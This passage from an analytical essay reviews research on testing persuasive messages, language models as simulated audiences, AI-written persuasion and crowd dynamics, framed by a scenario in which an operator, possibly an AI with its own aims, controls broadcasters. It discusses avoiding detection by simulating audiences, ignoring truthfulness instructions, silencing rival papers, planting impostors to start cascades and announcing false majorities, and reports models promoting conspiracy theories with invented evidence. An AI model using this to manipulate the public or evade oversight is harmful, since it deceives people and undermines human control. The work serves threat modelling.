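An operator would need far fewer tests if general rules predicted which messages would work best. To look for such rules, Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code each advertisement's tone, speaker, emotion, use of facts, production quality and other features. Out of 39 comparisons, only one feature had a significant effect in the same direction in every election where they could check it. "Pushier" advertisements, which told viewers more aggressively what to think, did better in both sets of 2020 races, but only on the candidate's popularity and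 not on votes. The assistants also had trouble agreeing on which advertisements were pushy. According to the errata, the reliability of a single rater was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Within one election, the main features together accounted for between 0 and 39 per cent of the variation in effects on votes, depending on the race. But features that predicted success in the 2018 downballot races failed to do so in 2020. As a possible explanation, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that whether an advertisement about a candidate's experience works may depend on whether an opponent has just attacked that experience.

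A message that does well in a test seems to keep its advantage for longer than any general rule drawn from the result holds true. Coppock and colleagues tested each of seven advertisements in more than one week and found no significant change in their effects. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed tests of policy advertisements that other researchers had repeated after six months, and found that the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again. An operator could therefore keep broadcasting a tested message for some months, but would have to test again for a new subject or a new election.

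Swayable itself is more optimistic. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, it reports running tests for most campaigns in battleground congressional districts in 2025 and says that the top tenth of advertisements can persuade on any topic. But Swayable sells this testing, and if it picked the top tenth by their test scores, the winner's curse would make those advertisements look persuasive on every topic even if they were ordinary.

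### Headlines and clicks

The largest public collection of message tests comes from the website Upworthy, which experimented on the headlines and images of its articles. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments*, published the results of tests from January 2013 to April 2015. Tests usually had four or five versions, according to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, and the site recorded how many randomly assigned visitors clicked on each. Matias and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, warned that a technical fault had probably spoiled the random assignment in up to 7,004 of the tests, or 22 per cent.

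Differences in clicks can be much larger, relative to the average, than differences in political persuasion. In one extreme case, an article about a superhero's mental illness, 1.20 per cent of visitors clicked on the better headline and 0.27 per cent on the worse. Through testing, Upworthy and its competitors converged on headlines that withhold the interesting part of the story, a style now known as clickbait. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* describes it as so effective that Facebook changed its algorithms to limit its spread.

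The archive measures clicks, so it does not show whether readers believed what they read next. It is evidence that testing can help a newspaper or station win the attention it needs before it can persuade anyone.

### Matching messages to audiences

An operator might also choose the message that tests best with each part of the public. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues compared this approach with simpler ways of choosing messages. Targeting helped in some cases, but the benefit varied substantially between the two main policies studied and was smaller in a second experiment. MIT News reported that targeting by one characteristic worked as well as targeting by several. According to MIT Sloan, for example, combining ideology, age and moral values brought no further benefit.

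Targeting also increases the number of respondents that testing needs. If an operator chooses a message separately for each of four equal groups, each choice rests on a quarter of the respondents, and the extra noise can cancel the benefit of a better match. Coppock and colleagues found little difference between the responses of Democrats, Republicans and independents, which leaves little for targeting to exploit. A language model can tailor messages to each reader without a large stock of variants, but *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its single best message. Someone who controls a national broadcaster would therefore lose little by showing everyone the same programme.

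### Language models as test audiences

A simulated audience replaces human respondents with a language model. The operator writes a profile, such as a 54-year-old nurse in Ohio who usually votes Republican, and asks the model to answer a survey as that person would. The operator repeats this for thousands of profiles in the same proportions as the population, showing the model a message before the survey for half of them. The difference between the two halves' average answers is the predicted persuasion effect.

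Simulating audiences with language models became popular in 2023. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes two early efforts. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed backstories and compared its answers with real surveys. Aher and colleagues had models re-enact classic experiments and found that some results replicated while others were systematically distorted. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of these experiments were unpublished, so the model could not have remembered their results. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, foresaw "digital focus-groups" for testing influence campaigns.

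Later work has been less encouraging. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, showed that how closely a simulated audience's answers resemble those of real people, the usual check, is a poor guide to whether it predicts the effect of a message. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 climate messages or none, and had three language models answer in place of each participant. The models' individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, little worse than the 23 to 24 points for simple statistical models fitted to the human data. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the simple models.

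A 9-point error is several times the effect of a typical political advertisement. Much of it came from predictions of what people would do, and the errors for beliefs and policy support were smaller. In the human data, belief in climate change had almost no correlation with acting on it (0.11), while in one model's answers the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. The predictions would therefore be least reliable for an operator who wants people to act, such as by voting or enlisting.

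Li and Ji also tried to improve the models' prompts, as an operator would. Adding examples of similar respondents' answers made the simulated answers more realistic but made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. A prompt that reasoned from values to beliefs to norms reduced the error in predicted effects to between 5 and 6 points, but an operator choosing prompts by realism would not have selected it. All three models were small and, by late 2026, old, so these figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

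Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested newer models on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines, each pair written for the same article, by asking which headline had won more clicks. Guessing would be right half the time. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right 53.7 per cent of the time when asked which headline it would click as a reader, and Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, was right 72.1 per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B reached 86.5 per cent after training on clicks from earlier Upworthy tests.

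The research assistants' categories gave no general rule for predicting which political advertisements would win, but a model trained on thousands of headline tests learned patterns that held for later articles. Prediction may have been easier because the headlines all came from one publisher within about two years. The pairs also had clear winners, which made them easier to predict. The method worked only where the text mattered to the outcome. When Jung and An tried to predict how long people would watch short videos, both kinds of model performed close to chance.

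The untrained models systematically misjudged headlines with question marks. These headlines tended to lose, but the small model favoured them, and Opus 5.5 predicted less than half of their disadvantage. Jung and An, who work for a company, also summarise similar recent findings. Graeber and Roth's (2026) review of more than 100 simulation studies found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size. In another study, simulated customers voiced only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy.

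Simulated listeners in conversations are too easily moved as well. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of its human participants barely changed their minds, while the rest moved substantially. An ordinary language model playing the listener did not reproduce these patterns and responded too readily to a naive persuader. Replacing it with a more structured simulator changed which AI persuader performed best, so an operator relying on a poor simulator could choose the wrong message to broadcast.

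Simulated audiences can also vary too little from person to person, so they miss stubborn minorities and make the public look more agreeable than it is. A model has less text to learn from about small or poor communities, and may fill the gap with stereotypes. Li and Ji found almost no relation between how realistic the answers for a country were and how accurate its predicted effects were, so an operator could not tell from realistic answers which parts of the public the simulation had got wrong. A model trained before a scandal broke has no data on how people feel about it. If what persuades voters changes from one election to the next, an operator cannot work it out from past elections.

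### What a simulated test can replace

For choosing a message, it doesn't matter if a simulated audience overstates every effect by 9 points, because the ranking stays the same. What matters is the correlation across variants between the simulated effect and the true one. Call it a. If both are normally distributed, the formula for the gain becomes:

expected gain = e(K) × a × τ

A test on real people follows the same formula, and the correlation a rises towards 1 as more people take part. With τ at 1 point and σ at 25, testing each variant on 1,000 people gives a correlation of 0.78. A simulated audience with a correlation of 0.5 is as accurate as a test on about 200 real people per variant, and using it on 10,000 variants costs almost nothing. The winner would gain about 1.9 points, nearly as much as the 2.0 points from testing 100 variants on a total of 100,000 real people.

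A better plan is to use the simulated audience to cut 10,000 variants to 100, then test those on 100,000 real people. The expected gain is then about 3.0 points, the same as from testing all 10,000 on ten million people. Even a mediocre simulator can save many interviews, since the combined gain would still be about 2.4 points with a correlation of only 0.2.

The size of the correlation for political messages is much less certain. If the Upworthy pairs had been random, Opus 5.5's 72 per cent would imply a correlation of about 0.64. But the pairs were chosen for clear winners, so the true figure is probably lower, and it applies to clicks. The operator can find the correlation for political messages only by running real tests on the current subject and comparing the results with the simulator's predictions. Training a simulator on past results, as Jung and An did, still requires people, because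 it relies on thousands of earlier experiments with real visitors.

Adding simulated respondents helps only up to a point, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't correct its systematic errors about people. Retesting the winning message on the same model doesn't correct them either. If a message won because the model scores question marks too highly, it will win again for the same reason. As the operator tests more variants, a larger share of the top-ranked messages will be there because of the model's errors. If the model's scores are negatively correlated with the messages' effects on real people, the shortlist will be worse than a random one.

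An AI with aims of its own would have a particular reason to rely on simulation, because it could choose its messages before it had access to any audience and without surveying 100,000 people, which might attract attention. But if it skipped testing on real people, it would discover the simulator's mistakes only after the broadcast.

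## How persuasive AI-written messages and AI conversations are

Testing shows how much better the winning message is than an average one. The winner's total effect also depends on how persuasive the average message is, and an AI might raise that average by writing better messages. Researchers have measured how persuasive AI-written messages and conversations are by randomly assigning people to read political texts that language models wrote, or to discuss politics with the models.

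### Single messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy, read a message and rated the policy again, while a control group read about an irrelevant topic, such as the history of skiing. The AI messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points. Across four other policies, including a carbon tax, they raised support by about 3.2 points. Messages written by ordinary members of the public did about as well, raising support by 3.4 points for the smoking ban and 2.4 points for the weapons ban.

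Writing as persuasively as ordinary people is not much help to a broadcaster who can hire professionals. The messages also worked better on readers who already favoured the policy, which makes them less useful to an operator who needs to convert opponents. Readers thought that whoever wrote the AI's messages was better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers, but was also less original and told fewer stories. Of the readers of an AI message about weapons, 94 per cent assumed that a human had written it.

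Newer, bigger models than GPT-3 may not write much better leaflets. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, found that gains in persuasiveness shrink sharply as models get bigger. According to an earlier version, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), the experiment tested 720 messages by 24 models on ten American issues with 25,982 participants. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so a model that already does both reliably has little more to gain that way. This gives some reason to doubt that a large gain in intelligence brings a similarly large gain in persuasive power. However, the experiment did not include models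 trained specifically to persuade.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders, with a total of 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, or half a point if the standard deviation is 25 points, and chance could easily explain it. The seven studies include Bai and colleagues' work, so the meta-analysis is only partly independent confirmation of it. Results varied widely between studies. Four used single messages and three used conversations, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The average could therefore hide a real advantage for recent models in conversation.

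### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI conversations. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a 200-word message by the same AI.

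With GPT-4o, conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the static message (a gap of 2.9 points), and with GPT-4.5 it was 52 per cent more persuasive (3.6 points). These figures imply that the static messages moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the 10 or slightly more that conversations achieved. The static messages' effect was also much larger than the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues measured, perhaps because the models were newer or because British participants had weaker opinions on many of the issues.

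Part of the gap between the two formats may come from length. Nine minutes of conversation contain far more argument than 200 words, and the experiment did not include a leaflet as long as a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages that drew people into an interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants than the earlier studies that found no advantage for conversation, so their result is stronger evidence that one exists. It is still unclear how much of the advantage comes from answering the listener and how much from saying more.

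Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among the models they had given the same conversational training, using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.8 points. The best results came from post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

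The researchers also trained models to persuade, using two methods. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations brought no significant gain. For the other method, they trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar.

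Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, some based on well-known theories of persuasion. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which uses sympathetic questions and personal experience, both did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive.

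The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between all the experimental conditions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, and models that make many claims may differ in other ways. But the instruction to use facts, which the researchers assigned at random, raised both the number of claims and persuasion.

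Personalisation, by contrast, made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found a similar result for static messages. But the conversation experiments varied only the information the AI had about people beforehand, and in every conversation it could still respond to what the person wrote.

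The AI's claims became less accurate as it gave more information. Across all conversations, 81 per cent of its claims were more accurate than not, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims may not have helped to persuade people, though. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones that support its case. An operator with time to research a leaflet would be less likely to run out.

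Combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

AI conversations can change people's views of candidates as well as policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. An AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points. As with advertisements, the effects were smaller in the American presidential race, but they were still larger than the 0.8-point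 effect of an average advertisement in 2020.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent AI models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, 6,923 British participants exchanged text messages with an AI or a human, without being told which. The first three experiments covered ten policy questions, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

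The human persuaders came from four groups. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

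| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Lead of the AI over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see the AI's instructions, how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they made more factual claims but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

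The AI lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when it had to write messages about as long as theirs and wait about as long before sending them. Without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion. The AI's lead therefore seems to have come from the amount of information it gave, and there was no sign that it had a rhetorical skill the debaters lacked.

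Text chat suits the AI better than some of the human persuaders, such as canvassers, who usually speak to people in person. The software also prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. Everyone was talking to a stranger, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a trusted presenter.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a bonus of one pound, any part of which they could donate to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than 800,000 pounds for the same charity. Donations are better evidence than survey answers because they cost the participants money, but giving a few pence to a popular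 charity is far easier than changing one's vote or enlisting.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. If static messages fade at the same rate, a leaflet that initially moves opinion by 7 points would leave a change of about 1 point after five to ten months.

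### Whether the truth has an advantage

An operator would find it harder to make the public believe something untrue if false messages were much less persuasive than true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

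The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference in size that chance could explain. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, did about the same. Participants also thought that the AI promoting the theories had better arguments and taught them more. However, arguing against a theory was more likely to cause a large change in belief. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory and in 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

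The participants were all undecided at the start, so the results may not apply to people who already reject a theory. The study also had no control group, but earlier studies had found that unrelated conversations hardly change such beliefs.

In another experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to refute them hardly changed. In 15 per cent of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before.

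Requiring the AI to be accurate did not remove the danger altogether, because it could still choose true facts that suggested a false conclusion. Similarly, among the conversations promoting a theory without this requirement, even the most accurate quarter raised belief by 11 to 12 points.

A fourth experiment allowed the models to invent evidence, and their safeguards varied greatly. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theories and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can make a model that resists such instructions, but an operator could still choose another model or remove the safeguards, as the researchers did in the first experiment. If the AI itself is the operator and has its own aims, it may not follow an instruction to be truthful.

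Corrections worked very well in the first experiment. Participants immediately received a full admission that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted each of its false claims. Belief then dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But in the broadcasting scenario, a correction would have to come from a rival whom the operator had not silenced and reach the people who had heard the original claim.

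Changing people's beliefs also did not reliably change what they were willing to pass on. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, the proportion rose by about 9 points at most, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about claims they might have to defend in public. The posts were hypothetical, but if people behave the same way outside the experiment, a false message would spread less easily from its first audience than its effect on belief suggests.

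### What a press or station can use

The AI's measured lead over expert humans comes from conversations, where it quickly gives one person a lot of information and responds to what that person writes. A leaflet or broadcast can't do this. A radio phone-in can answer one caller, but the answer helps persuade other listeners only if they share the caller's doubt.

A broadcast can still carry a lot of information. At 294 words a reply, the AI produces about 1,800 words in a six-turn conversation, which a presenter could read aloud in about 12 minutes. If each additional fact makes any listener slightly more likely to be persuaded, a programme packed with facts could have much of the same effect. But if more facts help because they raise the chance of including the one that persuades a particular person, some of the benefit depends on people listening until they hear it. A bored listener can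 switch stations, whereas participants had a paid survey to complete. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that such long, attentive conversations would be easy to reproduce outside a survey, and the same doubt applies to a long programme full of facts.

A broadcaster can still use AI to write, select and repeat static messages, and the AI can research the arguments thoroughly before printing. Training may also make static texts more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model wrote more persuasive texts after training on persuasive arguments, although the experiment was small and not preregistered. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, so telling the public that an AI wrote the messages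 might not help much.

Testing many AI-written messages and using the best one could close much of the remaining gap with conversation. In two of Bai and colleagues' experiments, some participants read a message that another person had picked as the best of five written by the AI. These messages were about 0.9 points more persuasive than unselected ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A perfect judge choosing from five messages would gain about 1.2 times the spread of their true effects, so if the 0.9-point estimate is right, that spread was at least 0.8 points. With a spread of 1 point, testing a hundred messages on 100,000 people and using the best would add about 2 points to the 7 that an average AI message achieved in Britain. That would be within about a point of an ordinary AI conversation, but still far below the 15.9 points estimated for the most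 persuasive combination.

The effect of repetition is harder to assess because these experiments did not expose people to the same message week after week. A station can easily reach its audience again, while an AI has to persuade each person to start another conversation. If each broadcast renewed part of an effect that would otherwise fade, the effect of a weak static message could last longer than that of a single strong conversation. But repetition might bore people or give them time to think of objections.

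## How opinions spread through crowds

A station's listeners may repeat its message to people who missed the broadcast, and others may go along with it because everyone around them seems to agree. How much this helps the operator depends on how crowds behave, and the classic theory of crowds implied that propaganda would work very well.

### The suggestible crowd and its critics

The French writer Gustave Le Bon argued in *The Crowd* (1895) that people who join a crowd lose their individual judgement. In his view, being in a large group makes them feel powerful and anonymous, emotions spread between them like an infection, and they accept suggestions almost as if hypnotised. He therefore advised leaders to assert and repeat their claims instead of arguing for them. Le Bon thought that scattered people could become a crowd too, for example during a great national event, so his theory also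 applies to newspapers and radio. His evidence was mostly anecdotes, many from the French Revolution.

The founders of public relations shared Le Bon's fear of crowds and offered to manage them. Gehl and Lawson's *Masters of Crowds* describes how Ivy Lee, a publicist heavily influenced by Le Bon, argued in 1915 that crowds crave leadership and will follow demagogues if experts don't lead them. Edward Bernays and Doris Fleischman, who started a public relations firm in the 1920s, wanted to study the "group mind" with polls and interviews, then use newspapers and radio to win support for their clients' programmes. They called this the engineering of consent. Their approach closely resembles the AI scenario, except that people did the research and writing.

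Bernays relied on group leaders as well as on the suggestibility of crowds. In *Propaganda* (1928) he wrote that anyone who influences the leaders of a group also influences the group. By his own account, he once promoted bacon by having a doctor ask thousands of colleagues whether a hearty breakfast was healthier than a light one, and newspapers then reported that they said it was. That campaign worked through people's trust in doctors and didn't require anyone to lose their judgement in a crowd.

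Later research found that crowds are much more selective than Le Bon supposed. In *The St. Pauls' Riot* (1984), the social psychologist Stephen Reicher reconstructed a 1980 riot in Bristol from interviews and other accounts. After police raided a café, a crowd stoned the officers, drove them out of the neighbourhood and stopped at its edge. It largely spared homes and local shops. When one person threw a stone at the police, others joined in, but when someone broke a bus window, people disapproved and nobody followed. Reicher concluded that people in a crowd act on a shared identity, in this case as residents of St Pauls facing the police, and copy only actions that fit it.

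Rioters may remember their riot as more principled than it was, but experiments support Reicher's account. *Deindividuation and Antinormative Behavior* (Postmes and Spears, 1998) combined 60 studies of the idea that anonymity in a group frees people from social norms. It found little support for the idea, and anonymous group members tended to follow the norms of the situation more closely. A broadcaster can therefore expect a crowd to take up a message that fits what its members already think people like them should do. The crowd may ignore or attack an outsider who asks for something else, however often the station repeats the request.

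### Whether ideas are copied

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a piece of culture that passes from brain to brain by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a fashion in clothes. Memes vary, as genes do, and the ones people copy most become common whether or not they are true. On this view, an operator could breed memes by testing how often people repeat each version of a message, as well as how much it persuades them.

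The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000), argued that people seldom copy ideas the way cells copy genes. Suppose one person copies a meaningless scribble, a second copies the copy, and so on. By the tenth drawing, little of the original is left. A five-pointed star survives the same process because each person recognises a star and draws their own, correcting the last person's mistakes. According to Sperber, most ideas spread like the star. People reconstruct them from a few cues and what they already know, so retellings drift towards forms they find natural.

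Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains*, studied how real news changes as people pass it on. The first person in each chain of ten read articles about the benefits and harms of a disputed antibacterial chemical, then told the second person about it, who told the third, and so on. The message grew shorter and less accurate, and a growing share of it was about the harms. People late in the chain judged the chemical largely by the views of those who had passed the message on, and the original articles had little influence.

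Retelling a message destroys much of what an operator gains by testing it. If a leaflet did best in tests because of careful wording or a well-chosen statistic, its readers will probably repeat neither to their friends. An alarming message close to what people already suspect would survive retelling better, but it would also spread fairly well without testing.

### Thresholds

Whether people join in may also depend on how many others have already joined. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that would have to join first. Instigators have a threshold of zero. Respectable citizens, who have more to lose from an arrest, may have thresholds of 80 or 90 per cent.

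In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody else would join. That change would raise the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

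The same kind of jump occurs when thresholds follow a normal distribution. If thresholds in a large crowd average 25 per cent with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about 4 per cent of the crowd ends up acting. With a standard deviation of 13 points, nearly everyone acts. A reporter might call the first crowd peaceful and the second radical, though their members hardly differ.

This makes crowds very hard to predict, even for a powerful AI. Surveys measure averages well, but here the outcome depends on small details of the distribution of thresholds, and people may not know at what point they would join in something they have never done. But interfering can be much easier than predicting. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, one impostor who also broke a window would bring the number of rioters to two. The two people with thresholds of 2 would then join, and the rest would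 follow.

One impostor is enough only because someone else is ready to join at each later step. If everyone but the instigator had a threshold of 50, the operator would need 49 impostors. The model also assumes that everyone can see everyone else and that each person's threshold is the same for any kind of act, but the crowd in St Pauls would have needed far more encouragement to attack a bus than to attack the police.

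### Information cascades

People may also follow others because they assume others know something. In an information cascade, it makes sense for each person to ignore their own evidence and copy the people who chose before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that perfectly rational people can all make the wrong choice in this way.

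Suppose people decide one after another whether a new medicine works. Each has some private evidence, such as a relative's experience, that points to the right answer two times in three. They can see what earlier people decided but not why. The first person follows their own evidence. If the second person's evidence points the same way, they make the same decision. If it points the other way, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin.

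| First two choices | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5/9 | Everyone else chooses correctly |
| Both wrong | 2/9 | Everyone else chooses wrongly |
| One of each | 2/9 | The third person starts afresh |

If the first two people agree, the third copies them even with a signal that points the other way. That signal cancels out the first person's choice, but the second person's choice is still weak evidence for the same option. Others can't infer the third person's signal from this choice, so the fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. The probability of eventually getting a wrong cascade is 2/9 ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If people followed their own signals to break ties instead of tossing coins, it would be 20 per cent. If 100 people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once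 in a thousand times.

An operator who could plant the first two people would decide the outcome every time, provided that nobody suspected them, but the result would be fragile. Even after a million people have chosen the medicine, a careful observer would be only 71 per cent sure that it works, because only the first two choices contained information. One unfavourable public report, as reliable as a single private signal, would lower that to 56 per cent, and the next person whose own signal was unfavourable would refuse the medicine. Bikhchandani and colleagues use cascades to explain both why people conform and why mass behaviour is fragile. An operator who starts a false cascade therefore has a strong reason to silence even one rival newspaper.

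Real people form cascades, though less readily than the theory predicts. Anderson and Holt (1997) ran a laboratory test that Neill, in *Cascade Effects*, gives as a clear case of the model. Participants took turns guessing which of two urns a ball came from, each using a private draw that pointed to the right urn two times in three. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and found that people gave their own evidence too much weight and often failed to copy others when they would have gained by it. This tendency protects a group, because people who act on their own evidence reveal it to everyone else.

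Neill also discusses reputational cascades, in which people go along with the majority to protect their standing, as some participants did in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. These cascades are harder to end with better evidence, because people may already know that the majority is wrong.

### Common knowledge

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe explained that public messages matter because they create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People need common knowledge when they want to act only if others act too.

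Suppose 100 people would each refuse to pay a hated tax if at least 60 others refused. None of them would refuse first, so Granovetter's process never starts. An operator sends each of them a private letter calling for a refusal on Monday. A reader who guesses that only 40 others received the letter will pay. Even a reader who guesses that everyone received it may pay, because the others may not have guessed the same. If they instead hear the appeal on a radio station that everybody listens to, each of them knows that the others heard it and that the others know this too. They can then refuse together without anyone going first.

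They may still all pay, because anyone who expects the others to pay does best by paying too. A broadcast makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it. Chwe supported his argument with evidence from American television advertising. Companies selling products that people prefer to use if others do, such as computers, tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and to pay more per viewer. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, when each viewer could be sure that millions of others were watching.

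*How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias, 2019) tested the idea more directly with a field experiment in a small Mexican community. Residents heard a radio soap opera that condemned violence against women, some privately on a CD and others together or over the village loudspeaker. There was no sign that private listening changed attitudes, but people who heard it publicly became less accepting of such violence and thought their neighbours had too. The experiment covered only one community, so the result could be different elsewhere.

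Broadcasting therefore has an advantage over private conversation with an AI. A chatbot may persuade each person more strongly, but none of them can tell how many others it has persuaded. A station can also change what people do without changing what they think of the issue. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found in *Misperceived Social Norms* that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from about 23 to about 32 per cent. A station could announce a false majority and might get a similar response until people found out from each other what they really thought.

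### Visible popularity and unpredictable success

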